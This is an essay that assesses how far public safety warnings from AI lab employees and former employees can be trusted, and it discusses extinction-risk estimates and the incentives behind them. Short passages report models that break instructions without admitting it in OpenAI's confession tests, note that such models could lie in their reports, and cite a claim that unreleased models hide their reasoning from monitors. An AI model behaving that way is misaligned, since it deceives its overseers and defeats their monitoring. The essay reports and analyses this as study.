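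On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks the net effect depends on how safe the best practices are. Someone who thinks careful engineering will be enough can reasonably welcome both races. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks the gain in safety does not outweigh the extra speed. CA23, who rejects the strategy as a whole, still thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

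Influence helps only if the company uses it to obtain stricter rules, and the evidence from Congress is mixed. Anthropic supported SB 53 in California, but it later shared a draft federal bill that, by Calvin's account, would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and doubted that it was better than no bill. Amodei took a stricter line in his essay of 30 November, writing that federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed, and that regulators should be able to block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

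### Amodei's reply on handing power to AI

Even a lab that solved alignment and kept its lead would have to decide what to do with a superintelligence. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that executives at rival companies were resisting a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Her evidence included unnamed sources and an Anthropic slide from several years earlier, revealed in a lawsuit, that described the company's "vision for a better world" as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

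Amodei replied at length on X the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that "legitimate democratic processes" should govern AI. He argued that better or faster decisions by a more centralised system would not justify giving up self-determination, just as efficiency does not justify autocracy.

He accused the article of confusing AI that governs people with AI that completes a task from beginning to end. In Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), which reprints a second Axios story, his examples of such tasks include driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He thought that automating more of these tasks would often be desirable and would save lives. He made exceptions for automation that destroys jobs too quickly and for recursive self-improvement.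 He did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models "fully autonomously", and said that "we may want limits", but did not say where they should lie.

His distinction fits some of his own earlier remarks better than others. In a New York Times interview in February, he said he wanted to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, which could refer to tasks such as driving. In late 2024, he forecast that AI systems would become the leaders and give orders to people and to other AI systems. The Straits Times points out that his reply did not address these remarks. The forecast was not necessarily a wish, but someone who expects machines to become the leaders should explain how people will stay in charge of them.

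Amodei complained that unnamed rival executives repeat slogans about human control without building anything different. The complaint seems partly fair. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes Altman calling a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", and notes that his position closely resembles Amodei's. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell products that take over more and more of people's work.

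In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic has no plan at all, though he does not accept that it is secretly planning a handover. He argues that strong forces would push people to hand over power once a superintelligence existed, and that every known alternative looks worse in one way or another. "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan," he writes. He thinks it is "kind of insane" to keep trying to build a superintelligence without knowing what to do with one, even an aligned one. In his reply, Amodei says clearly what he does not want, but he does not answer this objection. The objection also applies to OpenAI, even though Mowshowitz praised its essay on keeping people in control.

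In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) makes a more basic complaint about Amodei's appeal to democracy. He writes that nobody voted for companies to build AGI, and he thinks people would reject it if they had the chance. Amodei has since asked for a law that would let regulators stop a company from training a dangerous model. This would give elected governments a veto over particular systems, but the companies would still have decided on their own to build AGI.

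## Replies from staff who stayed

Amodei and Altman have defended their companies at length, but most of their employees have never explained in public why they still work there. Of the few who have, some think the critics have the facts wrong. Others accept many of the facts but believe that their company is improving, that leaks would make colleagues less frank, or that the labs would be more dangerous if careful people left.

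### How much safety work OpenAI did

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had earlier co-founded the software company Segment, wrote one of the most detailed favourable accounts of OpenAI. He worked there from May 2024 to June 2025, according to *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* (Shibu, 2025), and published *Reflections on OpenAI* on his own site three weeks after leaving. He reported no quarrel with the company, wanted a fresh start, and thought the quality of the work might draw him back.

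French-Owen wrote that safety was "more of a thing than you might guess" from reading OpenAI's critics online. Many people worked on hate speech, abuse, political manipulation, biological weapons, self-harm and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. Some people studied what he called theoretical risks, such as models that seek power or rapidly improve themselves, but from what he saw these were not the focus.

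French-Owen's account is a good reply to anyone who took Leike's line about "shiny products" to mean that OpenAI had stopped caring about safety. It does not rebut Leike's narrower complaint that the company spent too little effort preparing for future models. They largely agree on how OpenAI divided its work, but disagree about whether it should have worked more on the risks French-Owen called theoretical.

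French-Owen also admired habits that David Robinson would later blame for OpenAI's failures. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and his team built Codex, a coding agent, in seven weeks. Five of them stayed up until 4 a.m. to get it running before the launch. Researchers chose problems that interested them, and work that people considered boring or already solved probably wouldn't get done. That can be an efficient way to invent products, but the redundancy Robinson wanted consists largely of boring work, such as building a second barrier behind one that everybody thinks is sound. French-Owen liked the company and had no reason to exaggerate these habits, so his account is useful support for Robinson's description of them. It is weaker support for Robinson's view that they were dangerous, because French-Owen worked mostly on products and warned that no single experience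 was typical of a company that grew from about 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in a year.

He thought OpenAI should publish much more of its safety work. Its researchers have since started a blog for work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published", as they write in *Hello World*. Outsiders can now examine more of this work, but OpenAI still decides what to publish.

Current employees have also disputed specific charges. The anonymous member of the preparedness team who defended the GPT-4o tests had worked on them, so his account is stronger evidence than a spokesperson's.

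Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, defended Altman himself in a thread in November 2023, days after the staff revolt that brought Altman back. Achiam (2023) called Altman's record on AI safety "far from perfect" but much better than most alternatives. He began by disclosing that he stood to gain financially from OpenAI's success and invited readers to discount his views accordingly. He also said that he had strongly opposed commercialising AI in 2019 because he feared what the incentives would do to the company. He may have changed his mind because OpenAI behaved better than he expected, or because he had spent four more years working there.

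Achiam mostly discussed things that people outside OpenAI could observe, so readers could check his argument without trusting him. This also limited his argument, because the directors who dismissed Altman complained that he had kept them badly informed, and nobody could check that from outside.

### The argument that things are getting better

Boaz Barak, a computer science professor at Harvard who also works on OpenAI's alignment team, accepts much of the critics' case. The first claim in his essay *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), published on the blog Windows on Theory, is that "AI safety will not be solved on its own". He expected companies to invest more in safety as they gave AI more important work, but thought markets and institutions adapt too slowly for anyone to rely on this. He also doubted that an AI system doing scientific research would solve the problem, although OpenAI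 had built its Superalignment plan around a similar hope.

Barak is more optimistic than the critics about how AI will progress. In September 2025 he responded to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Barak agreed that AI would not be safe by default, but he thought the book drew too sharp a line between today's systems and superintelligence. The case for iterative deployment also assumes gradual progress, and both sides can cite the events of 2026. OpenAI did learn from the Hugging Face attack and tighten its controls, but gradual progress can still lead to a sudden failure.

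Barak can also point to research on training models to admit misconduct, which he described in a January 2026 post, "Why we are excited about confession!" After answering, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the report only for honesty, so admitting to a shortcut does not reduce the model's reward for its answer. In tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, OpenAI found that the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average.

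That is useful progress in monitoring, but much work remains. If the same rate applied to 1,200 agents, the number in the Hugging Face test, about 50 would misbehave without admitting it. The method also depends on the model recognizing that it has misbehaved, and a model that deliberately deceives its developers might learn to do so in its report as well.

Staff who say their company is improving are replying to people who call it careless. They may be right, but that would not necessarily answer Miles Brundage, who left open whether any lab was on track. Barak himself wrote in a March 2026 post on Windows on Theory that "we continue to see exponential improvements in capabilities". Alignment research can therefore make steady progress every year and still fall behind capabilities.

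Barak has been blunter about xAI, a rival. In July 2025, after acknowledging that he worked for a competitor, he called xAI's handling of safety for its Grok model "completely irresponsible". The criticism may have been fair, but an OpenAI employee risks much less by criticising xAI than by criticising OpenAI.

### Confidentiality and candour

Achiam made a different argument in June 2024, when the Right to Warn letter came out. He agreed that whistleblowers need protection and that public discussion of AGI risk is essential, but he objected to the letter's fourth principle, which would protect staff who published confidential information as a last resort. He thought this would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they judged it right, which he called "obviously crazy". He also thought some disclosures could themselves be dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted much of his reply in *OpenAI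 #8*.

His other objection was about trust inside the labs. Staff had always been free to talk publicly about AI killing everyone, he wrote, and their leaders had supported this even though companies have many reasons to dislike it. In return, staff followed one rule, not to share confidential information. If they broke it, product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings, the researchers would find out about problems too late to fix them, and the company would become less safe.

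Amanda Askell, who works at Anthropic, thought this need not happen. She said colleagues had invited her to discussions about launches to hear her ethical concerns, knowing that she might delay or stop a launch. She said they did not want to launch with a serious problem and trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience is good evidence that people will welcome a colleague who may object in a meeting, but weaker evidence about one who may later go to a newspaper, which was Achiam's main worry.

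Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who founded METR, said that she and many others had felt unable to share honest criticism beyond a small circle. She attributed this to confidentiality agreements, researchers' wish to seem neutral, and the labs' informal power to collaborate less with critics or make life harder for critics' friends. Some of these pressures leave no written trace, so Achiam may have sincerely believed that there was only one rule even though other people felt bound by more.

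Achiam suggested that the letter should have covered only discussion of risks that revealed no confidential material. That would have protected Kokotajlo when he criticised OpenAI's priorities, but not an employee who wanted to reveal the GPT-4 test in India, which was confidential. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who both signed the letter, said the aim was to get companies to set up a proper reporting procedure that people would use. Mowshowitz thought that companies like OpenAI probably wouldn't do this unless they faced consequences for not doing it, but he agreed with Achiam that the principle went too far.

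Achiam argued against the letter's remedy. He did not show that companies would disclose risks voluntarily, and did not defend OpenAI's exit agreements. His argument gained some support in 2026, when the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories spoke out without leaking anything, though OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed what they said.

### Working from inside

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published video interviews with 12 current and former lab employees in the autumn of 2026. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduced the risks, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI also said that his work there reduced large risks.

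Whether staff are right to stay depends on who would do the work if they left. If the company could quickly hire someone equally good and equally worried, their choice would make little difference. If nobody suitable wanted the job, it would matter much more. Nanda's argument could hold even if his employer is not ready for AGI, since a careful researcher might do the most good at a reckless company. It also does little to answer Jacob Coxon, who had not told researchers to resign.

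Richard Ngo applied a similar test to himself and reached the opposite conclusion. He left OpenAI in November 2024 because he found it hard to trust that his work there would benefit the world, according to El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas*.

*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that safety work at a lab can do harm, because techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn them into products. For example, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly for alignment, and OpenAI then used it to make ChatGPT helpful enough to sell. The post also warns that managers under competitive pressure can order researchers to do work they didn't sign up for. Defenders of these jobs replied that this had rarely happened to people OpenAI hired for alignment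 research. But OpenAI did reassign the Superalignment team before the team had finished its project.

Whether staff can change a company from inside is easier to investigate. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) summarises, in Chinese, New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The eight knew that AI was risky when they joined, and some joined for that reason. They lost trust in their leaders, who listened earnestly and promised to change but did not act. Kokotajlo described the same thing in 2024, saying that Altman claimed to agree with him about a "pivot to safety" but that little happened afterwards.

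These accounts are consistent, but they come only from people who gave up and left. Employees who raised a problem and saw their managers fix it had less reason to leave, and confidentiality would usually stop them from saying so publicly. The preparedness team's fallback plan for GPT-4o is one modest example that became public. Even Kokotajlo hoped his former colleagues would keep pushing for transparency from inside.

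Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that staff should object loudly and sometimes resign and speak out. He thinks this pressure works partly because many people at the labs want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies fear that their staff will see them as "the bad guys". If so, the people who leave give those who stay some bargaining power, because managers know that the next objection may end in another resignation.

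OpenAI's staff showed how strong that power can be when they revolted over Altman's dismissal in November 2023. They used it to support the chief executive against the board that was supposed to supervise him. Nothing on that scale has happened over safety, although Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported in October that elite researchers were leading a rebellion inside the labs.

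Staff can also disagree with their company without leaving or staying silent. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 over its agreement with the Pentagon. She thought surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight, and lethal weapons acting without human authorisation, deserved more deliberation. Barak, who stayed, also wrote about mass surveillance and red lines that month. He said that if it were up to him, the company would put purely beneficial uses such as science, healthcare and education first. Neither was discussing AGI, but the episode shows how little one can infer from someone staying in a job.

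### Staying without confidence

Several people who stayed are as frightened as those who left. Nanda put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks were still working at Anthropic when they publicly agreed with much of Coxon's warning. Staying therefore doesn't always mean that someone has confidence in their company.

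Palisade's interviews do not show how common such views are. Palisade said it found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams were over-represented. It had filmed 22 interviews but published only 12. Palisade also broadly agrees with Coxon, and its only interviewee from Anthropic, former employee Jeffrey Ladish, went on to run Palisade. The range of opinion was still wide. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half.

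A December 2024 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, published in September 2026, is a little more representative. The 1,489 people who answered a question about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power gave it a median probability of 10% and an average of 18%. Nanda's estimate is not unusual among them, though only about a tenth of the researchers contacted took part, and most were not lab employees.

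Irving also disagreed that companies are trapped in a race. He told Reuters that the labs exaggerate how much this is a coordination problem, and that a company could simply stop on its own. If he is right, staff who stay because "it is happening anyway" have a weaker excuse than they think, at least if enough of them could persuade their employer to stop.

### What each side stands to gain

Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that people were right to be suspicious of her because a lab paid her. Until 2024, OpenAI also gave staff a financial reason to stay after their equity had vested. In at least two share sales, it let current employees sell up to $10 million of their units but limited former employees to $2 million, according to a CNBC article quoted by Mowshowitz. OpenAI later said that its policy was to give everyone the same offers and that it did not expect to change this.

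Employees can also feel pressure to support their managers. In November 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner agreed that OpenAI's board should resign but declined to sign the staff letter because of its details. He said there was pressure to sign. Others may have signed because of that pressure, or because a planned sale of employees' shares was at risk if the company fell apart. The number of signatures is therefore poor evidence of how many people trusted Altman on safety.

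Leavers have incentives too. A resignation can bring fame, a book or a job at an organisation that needs the public to be worried, and someone who has given up a well-paid career has a reason to keep believing that leaving was necessary. But several gave up money to speak. Aschenbrenner lost his job just before nearly $1 million in equity vested, and refused to sign the exit papers that would have let him keep it. Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Other leavers had worked for years and presumably kept their vested shares, which could lose value if investors took their warnings seriously.

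A statement carries more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest. Hubinger's admission that there was no plan for aligning superintelligence is therefore stronger evidence than an accusation from someone who had left would be, and Brundage's advice to take jobs at OpenAI carries more weight than the same advice from a recruiter. French-Owen's praise is somewhere in between, since he no longer worked for OpenAI but hadn't ruled out going back.

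About three months after leaving OpenAI, Achiam commented on the company's dismissal of three safety researchers. He still opposed giving staff unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, which suggests that he had not held this view merely to please his employer.

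## How much the insiders could know

Insiders with something to gain may slant their accounts, and even honest ones can be wrong about things they could not see. The table below compares eleven claims by what each speaker could see from their job. A claim is confirmed if documents, the company or a second witness support it, and disputed if the company gives a different account. It is open if the evidence exists but is private, or if the date it predicts has not yet come. It is not checkable if no evidence could settle it in time to be useful.

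| Claim | Speaker | What the speaker could see | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI made leavers promise silence or risk their vested equity | Daniel Kokotajlo | His own exit papers | Fact | Confirmed |
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval | Daniel Kokotajlo | Colleagues' accounts | Fact | Confirmed |
| OpenAI's testers had one week for GPT-4o | Unnamed safety staff | Their own work | Fact | Confirmed |
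| OpenAI broke its promise of 20% of its computing power | Unnamed sources close to Superalignment | Requests and refusals | Fact | Disputed |
| Hundreds of engineers could have stolen OpenAI's best models | William Saunders | His own permissions | Fact | Open |
| Unreleased models sometimes hide their reasoning from monitors | Unnamed staff | Unknown | Fact | Open |
| Senior lab staff privately fear that AI could kill everyone | Jacob Coxon | Conversations at two labs | Fact about opinion | Confirmed |
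| No frontier lab is ready for AGI | Miles Brundage | Advice to OpenAI's leaders | Judgement | Confirmed on alignment, open on the rest |
| Serious mistakes are typical of how OpenAI works | David Robinson | Twelve launches | Judgement | Disputed |
| The industry will reach AGI by 2027 | Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI's research, as a forecaster | Forecast | Open until the end of 2027 |
| There is about a 50% chance that AI kills everyone | Geoffrey Irving | Alignment research at labs and a government institute | Forecast | Not checkable |

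### Where an inside view helps

The table contains only claims that made the news, so it cannot show how often insiders are right. Other people could look up or vouch for all the confirmed claims. Even Kokotajlo's secondhand report of the Indian test was specific enough for others to check. Direct access does not guarantee accuracy. Saunders overstated how well o1 had done in a programming contest, and Rosie Campbell seems to have confused the closure of one team with that of another.

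Staff are good sources on tests, resources and security, though they usually know only part of what matters. A tester knows when the model arrived and how long the tests took, but not what a longer test would have found. Researchers know which of their requests for chips managers refused, but rarely know how many chips the company has in total.

A company can often easily disprove a false accusation from its records. When five senators asked OpenAI about the 20% promise, it did not give a figure for its spending on safety. This is weak evidence against OpenAI, although labs also keep such figures secret for commercial reasons.

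Insiders are also better placed to know what their colleagues believe. Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, where he worked on Superalignment, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left. He was one of the eight former staff New York Magazine interviewed in October 2026. According to 不懂经, Wu said that OpenAI stressed the benefits of AI and so felt a need to play down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic needed a story in which its competitors were evil. Coxon and Shaya Zarkesh described a similar attitude to rivals at Anthropic. The three did different jobs there, which makes their agreement more convincing, though they may have discussed the subject or read each other's accounts.

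### The date of AGI

Insiders had little advantage in predicting AGI when Brundage wrote in December 2024 that all the evidence for fast progress was public. Their advantage was probably larger by the end of 2026, because the labs were keeping strong models to themselves and using them for research. According to 不懂经, Coxon was frightened by what he expected the next models to be able to do. Researchers still had to supply ideas and supervise the AI's work, but he thought a coming generation of models might have equally good ideas.

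Outsiders could not see the most important evidence in METR's November report on Anthropic because Anthropic had redacted it, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research. One sceptic wrote that the report "is missing too much." Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence.

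Anthropic's staff can therefore see better than anyone outside how much Claude speeds up their work, though McCandlish said it was hard to say exactly how much. Their advantage shrinks the further ahead they look. Whether AI will improve itself into a superintelligence depends on obstacles that nobody has reached yet, so employees can only guess at them.

Some evidence suggests that people close to the technology predict its near future better than good general forecasters do. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. The institute later reported that the superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.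 The experts were also much too cautious, and few of them can have known what the labs were about to release.

Insiders' forecasts are easier to judge if they say exactly what will happen and by when. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) explains that the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed this as a remedy for vague expert forecasts. Kokotajlo's forecast meets this standard fairly well because he gave a year. In November 2026 he wrote that an "intelligence explosion", a burst of AI improving itself, now seemed likely in 2027 "after all".

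Paul Christiano's warning that month is harder to test. Mother Jones quotes him, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster could kill very large numbers of people or somebody could overthrow the government. If neither has happened by May 2027, he could still say that there had been a reasonable chance. His September estimates were more precise because they included percentages and deadlines. Such warnings may also not be independent evidence, since Cotra, who is alarmed by the same feedback loop, is married to Christiano.

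### Irving's estimate of 50%

On 3 October 2026, the day Robinson's essay appeared, Geoffrey Irving wrote in Time that recent warnings about AI understated the danger. Financial Express quotes him as believing there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because of AI systems smarter than humans. He thought people's actions over the next two to ten years would decide the outcome. Irving worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, and is now chief scientist at an organisation called Resolution.

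Few people have seen alignment research from as many sides as Irving, but his 50% estimate did not come directly from that experience. According to the Ukrainian news site Glavred, citing the Express, he said he had long put the risk between 10% and 90%, could not narrow it down, and decided that the honest thing was to take the middle. His 50% therefore reflects how uncertain he is much more than how dangerous AI is.

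The middle of a range also depends on how one calculates it. The ordinary average of 10% and 90% is 50%. The geometric mean, √(0.1 × 0.9), which suits quantities that people disagree about by multiples, is 30%. If Irving had thought 1% as defensible as 10% and started his range there, the ordinary average would have been 45.5%, but the geometric mean would have been only about 9.5%. A critic should therefore ask him why he rules out 1%. Irving is well placed to judge that safety research is moving too slowly compared with capabilities, as he says, but that is not enough to exclude a risk of 1%.

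Like Irving, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has put the figure at 50%, "because I haven't got a clue how to estimate the real number", according to Garton Ash's *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (2026). On other occasions Hinton has said 10% to 20%. He told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The highest estimate in the same article is Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%. Yann LeCun puts the risk well below that of a nuclear holocaust.

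### The objection of Narayanan and Kapoor

In 2024, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no similar event has ever happened for AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that forecasters have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" that make their hunches better than anyone else's.

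They were writing about forecasters in general, two years before Irving's essay. But they republished the argument in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and said in a preface that the new estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones. Their objection applies well to Irving, given how he arrived at his figure. They do not accuse forecasters like him of trying to mislead, and they do not object to forecasting as a whole. Narayanan advises one of the Forecasting Research Institute's panels.

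A forecaster's track record does not solve the problem either. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied to the original essay that probabilities make people accountable, because others can track who predicts accurately. That works for events that happen fairly often. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1%. On a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better one would come out ahead. So someone who turns one-in-a-million risks into 1% risks can have an excellent record without anyone noticing the error.

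The best reply concedes that nobody can justify a figure of 50%. But nobody can justify a figure close to zero either, as Aryeh Englander pointed out in a comment on the blog AI Snake Oil. Governments still have to decide what to do, and doing nothing is sensible only if the risk is small. Ezra Karger, an economist who worked on the 2022 tournament, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that decision-makers rely on forecasts anyway, usually without admitting it, so it is better to write them down.

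The lowest estimates strengthen the reply. The median superforecaster in the tournament put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.38%, or about one chance in 20,000 each year if spread evenly over 77 years. If the superforecasters are right, the world is accepting a yearly risk of human extinction about half as large as American regulators' benchmark for damage to a reactor's core, an accident that may kill nobody. One reader of a post by Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, commented that a 2% risk and a 17% risk call for very similar policies.

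Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that even 0.38% may be far too high, and that policies can do harm. They think a state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, for example by banning the release of open models. Their answer is stronger against expensive or coercive measures than against outside testing, security rules and whistleblower protection, which are worth having even if the risk of extinction is tiny. These milder policies fit Englander's suggestion that governments should choose what works across a range of estimates. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, grants that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but says policymakers can handle uncertainty in ways other than asking for probabilities.

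Irving's experience is still useful. He knows which alignment methods researchers have tried, which have failed and how fast the work is going. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to his final figure, not to his reports on these subjects, which other researchers can check.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Arguments that AI will cause human extinction usually have several steps. Somebody builds a superintelligence, it has goals its makers did not intend, they fail to notice, they cannot stop it, and it kills everyone. A person who gives each of these five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, would put the chance of extinction at 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% a step it would be 59%, and at 70% it would be 17%. Two reasonable people could easily differ by 20 points at each step, and one's final estimate would then be more than three times the other's.

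Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, gave such chains of reasoning as one cause of his unease about high estimates of the risk. Another was that people who worry about AI have spent years finding and sharing reasons to worry, while few people spend their careers looking for reasons to be calm. A reader who has met ten good arguments for danger and two against should therefore not assume that the true balance is ten to two. Sempere still thought the risk was important.

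In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 3%, eight times the superforecasters' figure. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the finding that few people changed their minds in response to evidence, although the organisers paid people for persuading others. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, concludes from the disagreement that "we are clueless", in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). She still suspects that the superforecasters are closer to the truth, but if everyone is clueless, there is little reason to prefer their estimate.

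### Who speaks

The people who warn the public are self-selected, and most have left their jobs, though not necessarily for the same reason. The eight whom New York Magazine interviewed left in different years, and 不懂经 reports that some objected to military work. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, worried about a painful transition for workers, which she thought discussions of safety neglected. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) combined Mrinank Sharma's letter, Zoë Hitzig's objection to advertising and the departure of two xAI co-founders in one story. The number of resignations is therefore a poor measure of fear of AGI.

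Selection also happens when people join a lab. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people become AI researchers largely because they believe AI can change the world, and that their colleagues then reinforce the belief. Newport compares the labs' leaders to prophets awaiting a messianic age. This is a reason to doubt insiders who say AGI is near. It is less clearly a reason to think they exaggerate the danger, because optimists have more reason to join, and some of the most frightened people refuse to work at the labs.

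Employees who leave an AI lab lose access to its newest models and to the colleagues who explain them, so their knowledge goes out of date. Kokotajlo left OpenAI before it released o1, so he is an informed outsider on current models. His knowledge of how managers respond to complaints is probably still more accurate, since a company's habits tend to change more slowly than its models.

### What they cannot say

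Confidentiality makes warnings vague and therefore easy to dismiss. Forlini complained that Coxon had offered no screenshots, emails or examples of leaders ignoring a warning sign. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing new about their practices. Both criticisms are accurate. But Coxon was complaining about the whole AI race and had said he saw no compromise on safety at Anthropic, so he may have had no such evidence to show.

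Forlini also saw an advantage in his lack of detail, because other researchers might find it easier to speak if nobody expected proof. The drawback is that more people would make claims nobody can check. The companies also ask to be trusted without proof. When Anthropic redacts the main evidence in METR's report, readers have to take the company's word for how fast its research is moving.

### Shares and later jobs

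Coxon's finances were less simple than they had looked in September, because he had no Anthropic shares but still owned some in OpenAI. In November the political scientist Rob Reich pressed him about the OpenAI shares at Stanford University. "I like money, bro," Coxon replied, and he agreed that it was "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He also said he was not sure he had been right to leave, since he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back.

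Coxon pledged to donate his equity the same month, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter. A donation would end the argument about his motives, but it would not make his forecasts better. The shares were a weak reason to doubt him even while he held them, because he would have lost money if his warnings had led governments to slow OpenAI down. He could have gained only if frightening the public made investors more eager to buy.

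Many of those who left now have jobs that depend on public concern about AI. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts, and Brundage runs an institute that promotes audits. They might lose their livelihoods if they changed their minds. The best check on whether this influences them is what they said before they had these jobs. Kokotajlo was telling Altman to "pivot to safety" while he was still at OpenAI, so that view cannot have come from his current job.

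Jan Leike joined Anthropic eleven days after he criticised OpenAI, and Anthropic benefits from stories about careless rivals. But several people outside that rivalry confirmed his complaint about computing power. Wu and Coxon criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither company gains much from that.

### Is it marketing?

Evan Hubinger's post came weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and many people saw it as either a blunder or a calculated attempt to impress investors. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) counters that Hinton, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and other influential people had been saying similar things for years.

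The timing of these statements makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the fear for its share sale. It does not rule out a financial motive, since a company can believe in a danger and also profit from talking about it. Anthropic has been raising money from investors since 2021, partly on its reputation for caution. Véliz suspects that the talk is partly marketing for some people, and she warns the public about companies "selling risk management while increasing systemic risk".

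Companies can also face pressure to understate the danger, because lawyers, investors and regulators all give them reasons to sound reassuring. Wu described OpenAI as playing down the worst risks, and Coxon said that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. The charge that warnings are marketing therefore doesn't help much in judging whether lab employees overstate the danger. It is more useful to ask what a particular speaker would lose if people believed him.

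### Checks that do not depend on insiders

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares companies using published documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies, without relying on anyone's account of life inside them. A panel of outside experts grades each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. "Existential safety" covers whether the company has a credible plan, and does enough research, to keep much more powerful systems under control.

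In the December 2025 edition, the panel graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each got C+ overall, and Google DeepMind got C. None scored above D for existential safety, nor had any of the seven companies in the July edition. These grades support Brundage's statement that no lab was ready, and they also cover companies such as Meta and xAI, whose staff have given far fewer public warnings.

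The grades have limits. The institute campaigns on AI risk and picks the experts. One of them, Stuart Russell, had endorsed the Right to Warn letter, so the panel is not independent of the people whose warnings it might confirm. A company that keeps a good plan secret gets little credit for it. The experts graded the companies before the Hugging Face attack, the training pauses and the arrival of outside evaluators in 2026, so the grades describe the companies as they were a year earlier.

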